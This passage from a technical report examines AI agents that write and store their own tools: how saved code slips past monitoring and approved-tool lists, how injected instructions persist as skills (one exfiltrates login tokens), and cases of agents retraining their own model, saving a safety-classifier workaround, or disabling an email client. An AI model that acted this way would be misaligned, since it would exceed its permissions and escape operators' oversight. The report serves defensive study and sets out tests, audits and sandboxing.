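def translate_report(name, service=TRANSLATION_SERVICE):
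    """Return an English translation of a report."""
    text = Path("reports", name).read_text()
    return requests.post(service, json={"text": text}).text
```

This code works for ordinary reports, but it reads files and contacts websites with Python's own functions instead of the approved tools, so it skips both of the operator's checks. If `name` is a complete path such as `/home/ana/salaries.txt`, Python ignores the `reports` folder and opens that file. `service` can be any address.

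| | Approved tools | `translate_report` |
|---|---|---|
| Files it can read | Those in the `reports` folder | Any text file that the process may read |
| Where it can send text | The translation service | Any address that the process may contact |
| What someone monitoring the tool calls sees | Two calls, with the report's text in between | One call |

The approved list was not perfectly safe either, since it let the agent send any report to the translation service. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email, which are harmless separately but can leak data together. With a fixed list, an operator can at least look for such pairs in advance and put a check between the two calls. The operator can't add that check if a single tool reads the files and sends the email in one call.

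Rules that block particular commands have a similar gap. Hermes Agent lets users list commands it must never run, such as `git push --force`, which can overwrite other people's work in a shared project. According to Nous Research's *Security*, these rules match the text of a command and can't follow everything a script does. A rule could therefore block the command when the agent types it, but miss it inside a Python file the agent saved earlier. Nous Research recommends operating-system permissions and an isolated environment for anything the agent must not be able to do.

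### Instructions that outlast the session

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. If the agent keeps nothing between sessions, the attack ends with the session. An agent that saves tools can write the hidden instructions into a tool and run it again months later, without any further action from the attacker.

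Lin and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on two open-source agent systems, both running GPT-5, a 2025 model. One, Hermes, reviews its conversations in the background and writes skills from them. The other, OpenClaw, queues each proposed addition until the user approves it. The researchers wrote 40 attack scenarios and ran each three times. Ten scenarios aimed to corrupt the agent's behaviour, ten to expose the system's secrets, ten to exhaust its resources and ten to collect private data about users.

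| Route into the system | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Hermes, background review | 0 of 40 |
| Hermes, installation from a public hub, with a security scan | 1 of 40 |
| OpenClaw, approval queue | 40 of 40 |

In one scenario, a document contained a hidden instruction to pass on login details. Hermes wrote a skill that looked like a routine check of login tokens but sent each token to an outside address. In another scenario, which involved no malicious text, a user confided that work was overwhelming and that they were sleeping badly, and Hermes wrote a skill to search for signs of a person's emotional state.

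An attack counted as successful if its content persisted in the system, whether or not it later harmed anyone. OpenClaw got a perfect score only because all 40 proposals were still waiting for the user's consent. A user who approved everything would have let them all in, and Lin and colleagues did not test what real users would do. They present the comparison as isolating the effect of each system's design, but the two systems also differ in other ways. Hermes also has an optional approval step, so the results mostly reflect default settings.

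Other experiments have attacked agents through the skills they write. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) tested three forms of attack on AutoSkill, a system that generates and refines its own skills. It reports success rates between 43.5% and 54.6% when the attacker had four attempts, with the harmful abilities stored for reuse. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes malicious code that spreads itself after a coding agent writes it into its own store, and reports compromising six production agents this way. It also cites an attack that doesn't need malicious code. The attacker plants misleading experiences, and the agent draws overly general rules from them that later cause mistakes.

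Unintentional mistakes can persist too, as when Shao and colleagues saw agents reuse insecure tools. Suppose a fault affects one input in 100. A script that runs once has a 1% chance of giving a wrong result. If the agent saves the script and calls it on 200 unrelated inputs, the chance of at least one wrong result is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

A stored tool does nothing until an agent calls it, and the agents in Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' experiments hardly ever reused their stored tools. Low reuse limits the damage from accidental faults, but it gives less protection against attackers, who can try to have a malicious tool stored with a description that matches common requests. Lin and colleagues cite research in which attackers did something similar with an agent's stored memories.

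Deleting a faulty tool such as `translate_report` may not solve the problem, because other tools may still contain copies of its code and the agent's notes may still recommend the same method. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing these copies and notes, or on whether a problem returns when the agent resumes learning. It points out that one successful attempt is enough to demonstrate an attack, whereas demonstrating a recovery requires checking everywhere the fault could become active again.

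### Tools that other agents trust

An agent that finds `translate_report` in a shared library can't tell from its signature whether another agent wrote the tool at a user's request or after reading a malicious web page.

Hermes can save new skills directly to a folder that many agents share. According to Nous Research, it does so by default without asking anyone, and it can also change skills already in a shared folder if it has write permission. Hermes runs a security scan on skills from the public hub before installing them. It also scans skills that come with a software project, and loads them only after the user has marked the project as trusted. A skill from a stranger therefore gets more checks by default than one the agent wrote itself. Lin and colleagues object that this treats the agent's own work as safe, although the agent may have based it on a stranger's document.

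Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from authority to act on it. A system may keep a document without treating its text as instructions. Similarly, a tool's success on public reports is evidence that it is useful, but it is not approval to use the tool on personnel files.

*The Coding Agent Bootstrap* compares the problem to one the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a runnable program, and programmers use existing compilers to build new ones. Thompson showed that a compiler with hidden malicious code could insert the same code into every compiler built with it, even if the source code was clean. The comparison only partly fits stored tools, because anyone can read a Python file, though the file doesn't record what the agent had been reading when it wrote the code.

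### Evaluations that go out of date

Operators often test an agent's safety before they deploy it. Lin and colleagues describe an agent at time *t* as four components, θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ). These are the model, the prompts and memories, the tools, and the way the system connects its parts. The agent then changes according to

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where τₜ is the record of what it did and rₜ is the feedback it received. A test before deployment examines θ₀. If the agent writes 30 tools in its first month, Tₜ is different even though the model is the same. The old results are still informative about how the model responds to a harmful request, but they don't cover what the new tools let it do.

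Testing each new tool separately doesn't test how the tools work in combination. A library of ten tools has 1,023 combinations of one or more, and 20 tools have over a million, even ignoring the order of the calls. Most combinations are harmless, and tight permissions block many of the others, but nobody can test them all. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend checking safety when a change enters the system and again when the agent reuses it.

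Lin and colleagues go further and argue that agents that change themselves tend to become less safe over time. Their survey mixes measurements with reasoning and with other researchers' results:

| Claim in the survey | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hermes's background review let all 40 attacks persist | Measured |
| Hermes's scanner blocked one attack in 40 | Measured |
| Agents often create and reuse vulnerable tools | Shao and colleagues' experiment |
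| 17 of 25 areas of attack have no effective defence | The researchers' own ratings |
| Losing 1% of safety per generation adds up to 40% after 50 generations | Arithmetic on an assumed rate |
| Agents almost never give up an ability once they have it | Reasoning |
| Agents drop safety checks because they slow tasks down | Reasoning |

The 25 areas come from dividing an agent into five parts and its development into five stages. The survey's headline claim that Hermes's design exposes 3.5 times as many areas as OpenClaw's is based on seven areas for Hermes and two for OpenClaw. Earlier in the paper, the count for Hermes is four, which would make the ratio 2.

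The 40% figure is arithmetically correct, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605. But it assumes that every generation loses 1% and that nobody notices or corrects the loss. No experiment in the survey measured such a rate for tool libraries.

Test-Time Tool Evolution deletes rarely used tools when its library is full, and Hermes can delete its own skills, so the claim that abilities only accumulate is too strong. But neither rule targets dangerous tools, so a harmful tool that agents use often would stay. The claim about safety checks is plausible for a system that keeps whatever completes tasks fastest. If a version of `translate_report` that refuses private files fails more requests than one that accepts them, such a system will keep the unsafe version unless its scoring also rewards caution.

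An agent that adds tools also doesn't necessarily keep getting better at improving itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones. Existing studies do not show unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

### Whether saving a function adds any power

Many agents can run any code without first saving it as a tool. A programming agent with a command line can write a short script that reads a file and sends it somewhere, then write the same script again tomorrow. A sceptic can therefore argue that saving the script as `translate_report` gives the agent no new power. If so, rules about saved tools protect nobody, because the agent could do the same thing with code it doesn't save.

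Nous Research's *Event Hooks* applies similar reasoning to Hermes's hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. It argues that anyone who can write to the user's Hermes folder can already run code as that user by other means, so the hooks folder needs no higher level of trust than the rest.

Within a single session, the process's permissions limit an agent's code equally whether or not the agent saves it. An agent that had only a fixed list of tools gains a lot of power when it can write its own, but that power comes from running the code, not from saving it. Saving code can even make an agent easier to control, because people can read a stored tool once, test it and remove it, whereas throwaway code is different each time.

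A saved tool can run with permissions the agent didn't have when it wrote the tool. Suppose a malicious web page leads an agent to save a harmful tool on Monday, when the agent has no access to payroll data. On Friday the user gives it the payroll password for another task, and the agent calls the tool. The tool can now use that password, which a script run once on Monday and then discarded could not have done. In Hermes, a skill can list the passwords or keys it needs, and its scripts can use them directly once the user has supplied them.

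Sharing tools between agents has the same effect. If an agent without internet access saves a tool and an agent with internet access runs it, the code can do things its author had no permission to do. The sceptic's argument holds for one agent with one set of permissions, but not for a group of agents whose permissions differ.

Saved code may also get less scrutiny than throwaway code. To repeat a harmful action with throwaway code, a model has to write the harmful steps again, and each time it might notice the problem or refuse. When it calls a stored tool, it may see only the tool's signature, not the code. People probably also look less closely at a tool that has worked many times.

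This part of the reply is the weakest, because throwaway scripts can also escape scrutiny. Hermes checks commands against a list of dangerous patterns, but it doesn't apply that check to operations inside a Python script. Depending on the settings and where the user is working, Hermes asks for approval of the whole script once or not at all, whether the script is new or saved.

When a single agent runs briefly and keeps nothing, limiting the process's permissions matters far more than controlling the tools it writes. If tools last for months or pass between agents with different permissions, the tool library needs its own controls.

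### Documented cases

In a September 2026 case, an agent changed its own model. Irregular, an AI security company, used a single open-weights model, whose parameters users can alter, to power both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language called kelp, and at first it got every test query wrong.

In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, researchers told an agent that users were getting incorrect results and, without mentioning training, asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The agent decided that the model it shared with the application was the cause, trained it further and replaced it with the new version. That version then powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

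Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the model's parameters and to training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it without any hint in the task, but they completed the whole replacement less reliably. Irregular also showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later, and that the extra training could remove a refusal the model had learned.

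The design of this controlled experiment made retraining attractive, because no model could have known the invented language beforehand and the researchers had given the agent everything it needed to train and install a replacement. Still, the case illustrates the permission argument well. Training and deploying a model can each be ordinary engineering work, and the agent had the means to do both. But nobody had separately approved the combination, which changed every service that used the model. Any safety test of the original model would also have been out of date.

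Few documented incidents outside experiments involve a tool or skill that an agent wrote for itself. In the closest case, Claude Fable 5.1 saved a safety-classifier workaround as a skill during Anthropic's internal use. *EVOMAL* reports that malicious skills are already in circulation, but the ones researchers have detected came from human attackers.

*Agents of Chaos* shows that an agent can cause trouble by improvising even without writing a tool. An agent was trying to protect confidential information in an email, but its operator had given it no tool for deleting emails. It used its other permissions to disable its email client entirely, which was more disruptive than deleting the email, and did not properly check whether the information was gone.

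The number of known incidents may be small partly because operators can't always tell when code written by an agent was responsible. After a data leak, an operator may find the script that sent the files but have no record of whether a person or an agent wrote it.

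## Checks and limits that reduce the risk

A safeguard against one fault may do nothing about another. For example, a sandbox can stop `extract_archive` from overwriting a system file, but it won't stop `count_working_days` from returning 11 instead of 10. Better tests are the main defence against wrong answers, while security reviewers look for missing checks. Permissions limit the harm from faults that nobody noticed.

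### A test author who hasn't seen the code

A model's tests tend to repeat its misreadings of the task, so it makes sense to have a different person or model write the tests. What the test writer sees also matters. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, used 318 Java methods with known bugs. Eleven models wrote one set of tests from each buggy method and another from its fixed version, more than 100,000 tests in all.

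One of the methods checks whether two pieces of text are equal. Java can store text in several formats, and the buggy version wrongly treated "abc" in one format as different from "abc" in another. A model given the fixed code wrote a test requiring the two to be equal. When the same model was given the buggy code, it wrote a test requiring them to be different, which the buggy code would pass.

The test author should work from the user's original request and the tool's name and parameters, without seeing the implementation. The tool's description can't safely replace the request because it may contain guesses by the model that wrote it, such as "both included" in `count_working_days`. An author who reads the request about a ten-day deadline may notice that it doesn't say whether to count the end date, and can ask the user.

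This check requires an extra model call and perhaps a question. It won't catch mistakes that both authors tend to make. In an experiment by Ron and colleagues, programs written by models from different companies still failed on the same inputs.

The agent that writes a tool shouldn't see the tests used to check it. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write tests, ran each agent in one container and scored its tests in another. An early version still left backup files in the agent's container that could have revealed the planted bugs. Jing and colleagues repeated the affected runs, 8% of the total, and found no detectable effect on the results. Hidden tests also stop being hidden once the agent sees their failure messages, so developers should keep some tests back for a final check.

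### Grading the tests with planted bugs

A mutation score can help a developer choose which model should write the tests. When the models in Zhao and colleagues' study wrote tests from correct code, the models with higher mutation scores also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings (1 would be perfect). But the relationship was weak among test sets from the same model, so a higher score is a poor reason to trust one of those sets over another.

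Mutation testing plants bugs in code to see whether the tests catch them. Zhao and colleagues consider it inapplicable to code that is already buggy. It requires tests that pass on the existing code, so a developer would have to throw out any test that had exposed the bug. A new tool may well be buggy, so a developer should first check it against known answers. Mutation testing can then show whether the tests would catch mistakes in later edits.

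Most mutation tools make simple changes to code using fixed rules. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) instead gave a model the task, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked it for a bug that those tests would miss. The table shows how often code with a planted bug passed the existing tests but failed a larger set.

| Who plants the bugs | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| A model that sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
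| A model that doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a rule-based program | 4.4% | 5.7% |

For `count_working_days`, such a model might change the weekday check to this:

```python
if day.weekday() < 5 or count > 5:
```

The altered function gives the right answer for a single week, but it counts Saturdays and Sundays once the total has passed five. It passes both original tests and the later Monday-to-Friday test. A developer who saw this would know to add a test with a longer date range.

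*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) uses rule-based bugs because they don't depend on any model under test. With either method, some changes don't affect what the code does, so no test can detect them and a perfect score may be impossible.

Using a cheap second model to write the tests may save money but let more bugs through. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in several programming languages, smaller models often wrote tests that had moderate pass rates but caught few planted bugs.

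### Rules that must hold for every input

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts of a property-based test the generator and the oracle. The generator produces random valid inputs, and the oracle checks a rule on each one. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default. If one fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails.

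One rule for `count_working_days` is that extending a range by a week must add exactly five working days:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(start=st.dates(date(2000, 1, 1), date(2050, 12, 31)),
       length=st.integers(0, 1000))
def test_extra_week_adds_five(start, length):
    end = start + timedelta(days=length)
    later = end + timedelta(days=7)
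    assert (count_working_days(start, later)
            == count_working_days(start, end) + 5)
```

Nobody has to work out the correct count for any range. The test rejects a function that always returns 0, the version that special-cases 7 December 2026, and the planted bug that counts later weekends. But it accepts both the `<=` and `<` versions, because an extra week adds five days in either one. Another rule, that an order delivered on the same day took zero working days, would distinguish them, but only the user can confirm that rule. If public holidays matter, the rule that an extra week adds five working days is itself wrong.

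Models can write useful tests of this kind, but the instructions make a large difference. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, all of which the libraries' own tests missed. They gave agents the documentation but no description of the bugs. One prompt required a test that failed, and the other required the agents to use Hypothesis and write at least five tests of documented rules.

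| Model | Bugs found, open-ended prompt | Bugs found, property-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

With the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but usually stopped after finding one. A shorter prompt that told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification worked as well as the full property-based prompt. A developer who asks for "a test" may therefore get much less thorough testing than the model could do.

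Jing and colleagues also looked at why property-based tests missed bugs. In 31% of the sampled failures, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31%, the generator's range was too narrow. Ordinary tests failed for other reasons, most often because the expected answer was wrong, so the two kinds complement each other. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 86.8% of the bugs with the property-based prompt, and 95.1% when its results from both prompts were combined.

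False alarms from automated testing can take up a lot of a developer's time. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 Python packages. After leaving out the lowest-ranked fifth of all bug reports, they judged 56% of a sample of 50 to be valid. One real bug was in a function that should have split a dictionary into chunks but kept returning the first chunk. The agent caught it by checking whether the chunks combined to form the original dictionary. Another report concerned a date library whose Easter dates didn't always fall on a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intentional, because those dates used a different calendar.

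Naziri and colleagues tested ten large programs, including databases and compilers, with Claude Opus 5 in October 2026. Only nine of 30 sampled test failures came from real bugs, although maintainers later confirmed 65 new bugs from the agent's tests. Years of use have already exposed many of the bugs in such programs, so a larger share of failures would probably come from real bugs in a newly written tool.

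Property-based tests cost about $2.20 for each feature. Making a whole tool with ToolMaker cost an average of 94 cents, so adding these tests could more than triple the price. That may be reasonable only for tools that an agent will use often.

### What proofs can cover

A machine-checked proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. A model or a person then writes a proof that the code meets it, and a program checks each step.

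Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes another project, in which agents wrote most of a 1.6-million-line development to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel.

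A new tool written for one user is harder to verify in one respect, because it needs its own specification, whereas a security property such as "never writes outside its own memory" means the same thing for every library. In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming-competition problems, the strongest model wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. It produced the specification, code and proof together for 6.8%.

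That was in May 2026. Results vary widely with the task. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 92.7% of the programs in another benchmark, DafnyBench. They also found that proof checkers and ordinary tests measure different things.

A high verification rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with its own proof checker. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on the HumanEval programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had proved only basic facts about them, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a statement that referred to a definition in the separate specification.

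Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system that requires such a reference. Even then, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. A specification can be too weak to be useful. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets the specification.

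If the specification for `count_working_days` mistakenly said to include both dates, a proof would show that the wrong version met that specification for every pair of dates. A person therefore has to check the specification. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes this approach for parts of a compression library, where agents write and repair the proofs and people approve every change to a specification.

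### Reviewing tools for security flaws

Developers can start by telling the agent to assess each project and refuse unsafe ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with hidden malicious code, this instruction raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.70% to 68.5%.

The warning takes almost no effort to add, but both models still packaged nearly a third of the malicious projects. The refusal rate for malicious projects doesn't measure how many harmless ones the models would refuse. The experiment also used other people's code, so it doesn't show whether a warning helps agents avoid flaws in their own.

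Shao and colleagues propose, but did not test, two checks for tools that agents write themselves. A program would scan each new tool for known types of flaw before the agent stored it, and a language model would check the tool again whenever the agent reused it in a new setting. The second check could catch unsafe uses of a sound tool, but it would add a model call to each such reuse, reducing the savings from keeping tools.

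*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* tested a review step. Its system, EVOLVE, writes guardrail tools, which are functions that check whether an agent's planned action is dangerous. The instructions for writing them list ten types of security flaw to avoid. Even so, when EVOLVE ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or GPT-4o, a language model flagged at least one flaw in more than 20% of the new tools on average. It flagged 50% of the tools GPT-4o wrote for smart devices.

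EVOLVE runs each tool in a sandbox, then has an auditor review the code and the results. If the auditor finds a flaw, it rewrites the tool and checks again, up to three times. Tools that still fail don't enter the library. The table shows the largest drop that the paper gives in figures for each model.

| Model and type of task | Flawed tools before the audit | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, programming | 44.8% | 8.2% |
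| GPT-4o, finance | 15.9% | 1.9% |

The auditor is the same language model that wrote the tools, with different instructions, so it might approve its own mistakes. To check for this, four security researchers inspected samples of the tools without seeing the auditor's verdicts. They found flaws in 86 of 360 tools before the audit and in 26 of 360 after repair. The auditor had cleared 335 of the repaired tools, and the researchers found flaws in six of those.

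This is good evidence that a review helps, at least for the flaws on the list. The researchers checked for the same ten types of flaw as the auditor. Path traversal, the flaw in `extract_archive`, isn't one of them, so a tool could pass the audit and still write files anywhere on the computer.

### Limits that work when the tests are wrong

An operating system enforces permissions whether or not anyone has noticed a fault in the code. If a process can write to only one folder, a tool running in that process can't overwrite files elsewhere, even if every test missed the fault. This protection depends on running the tool with fewer permissions than the agent or the user has.

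Agents can still do useful work under narrow limits. Naziri and colleagues ran each agent session in its own container, where the agent could read the program's source code but write only to its working folder. In some of their runs, Jing and colleagues blocked every network connection except the one to the model.

A tool should have only the permissions its task requires. `extract_archive`, for example, only needs to read one archive and write to one folder, without network access. A developer could grant just those two permissions for each call, instead of giving the tool permanent access to the user's whole home folder.

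A tool shouldn't contain passwords or keys. For example, a tool that needs to look up a customer record can send the request to a small separate program that holds the password, checks that the request is for a single record, and forwards it. Malicious code in the tool can still misuse the allowed request, but it can't copy the password and use it elsewhere.

Some actions need a person's approval, which should depend on what the action will do, not on the tool's name. A tool called `translate_report` sounds harmless, but it could try to send the contents of `salaries.txt` to an unknown address. The program that displays the approval request has to get these details from the blocked file or network access, because the tool's own description may be false.

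| Fault | Limit that contains it | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| `extract_archive` writes outside its folder | Write access to that folder only | The archive replaces other files in the folder |
| `translate_report` opens a private file | Read access to the reports folder only | The tool sends a confidential report from that folder |
| `translate_report` contacts a stranger's address | Network access to the translation service only | The service receives text it shouldn't have |
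| `sync_directories` deletes other settings files | Write access to one file | The tool writes the wrong settings to that file |
| A malicious package runs code during installation | A sandbox with no passwords or private files | The code runs again later, with more permissions |
| `count_working_days` counts one day too many | None | The user penalises a supplier who delivered on time |

None of these limits stops the last fault, because the tool is supposed to return a number. The harm happens later, when somebody believes the wrong answer. Approval may not help either, since a person who sees "charge a late fee: delivery took 11 working days" has no reason to doubt the count. Showing the two dates and the rule next to the result would give them a chance to notice the error.

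These limits take time to set up, and they sometimes block legitimate work. Frequent approval requests are a particular problem, because people who see dozens a day may stop reading them. It's better to allow routine actions within narrow permissions and require approval only for the rest.

When no suitable container is available, EVOLVE can have a language model simulate a tool by predicting what it would do. This causes no damage because nothing runs, but the prediction may be wrong, so a simulation is not a substitute for a sandbox.

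### Records that make a tool traceable

After an incident, an operator needs to know which code ran, who or what wrote it, and where else it is in use. A record stored with each tool can answer these questions. The one for `extract_archive` might look like this:

```
name:         extract_archive
version:      3, with a fingerprint of the code
author:       coding agent, with its model and the date
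sources:      the user's request, Python documentation
tests:        14 passed on Python 3.12, 14 passed on 3.14
permissions:  read one archive, write to one folder, no network
used by:      import_invoices, restore_backup
expiry:       after three months, or when Python is updated
history:      versions 1 and 2 withdrawn, unsafe file paths
```

A record stored with each tool could include a fingerprint, a list of the sources the agent read before writing the tool, and an expiry date. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the tool's file. If someone changes the tool, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the old test results can't be mistaken for results on the new version. The list of sources would help an operator find every tool that an agent wrote after reading a particular malicious page. Once the expiry date passes, the tool must be checked again.

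When a developer withdraws a tool, the system has to block calls to the old version and alert whoever maintains the tools that depend on it. It should also search for copies of the code under other names.

The xv6 project already works in a similar way. Its agents keep shared work in a version-control system instead of in private notes, so the history of every file is stored. An automatic job continually checks that the proofs still hold and lists the assumptions the main result depends on.

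Official guidance covers many of the same points in more general terms. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list, which is voluntary, includes unexpected code execution, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and compromised components from outside suppliers.

In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, it asked the public for information on securing agents. The catalogue already covers minimal permissions, activity logs and software inventories. US federal agencies have to apply it, but it is optional for most private companies.

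### The archive tool from request to withdrawal

Suppose a user asks an agent to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent writes the first version of a function called `extract_archive`. A second model receives the request and the function's signature, with instructions to test every requirement in them. Because the user asked for the files to go into a given folder, one requirement is that no file may appear outside it.

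To test this rule, the generator has to produce unusual names. Random letters would almost never form a path that leads out of the folder, but this generator often does:

```python
part = st.sampled_from(["..", "a", "b", "notes.txt"])
names = st.lists(part, min_size=1, max_size=4).map("/".join)
```

On Python 3.12, the first version fails, and the agent adds a check on each file's path. The second version still has the flaw with links. It passes, even though the rule being tested is correct, because the generator makes only file names and no links.

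A security review can reject a tool that passed earlier checks. An audit for EVOLVE's ten types of flaw could miss unsafe archive extraction, but a scanner with a rule about archives would flag any call to `extractall` without a filter. The agent then writes a third version that uses Python's own filter.

Next, the developer plants a bug by removing the filter. At least one test should then fail on Python 3.12, but no test could detect the change on 3.14, where the filter is the default. The developer therefore has to run the tests on the oldest version of Python that the tool supports.

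If everyone had missed the flaw, a sandbox that allowed writing only to the output folder would still have blocked both the unusual path and the link. It wouldn't have protected files already in that folder, so each archive should be unpacked into an empty folder. The sandbox also needs a storage limit, because a small archive can expand until it fills the disk.

When the developer withdraws the first two versions of the tool, the record shows that `restore_backup` uses it. A search finds a copy of the old code that the agent had pasted into another tool under a different name. Both tools now call the third version.

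Months later, the agent uses the tool on an archive from a stranger. The check at reuse shows that the source is new, and the tool runs in its sandbox without passwords or network access. It unpacks every file correctly into the right folder, but one file is a price list with false prices, which the user may believe.
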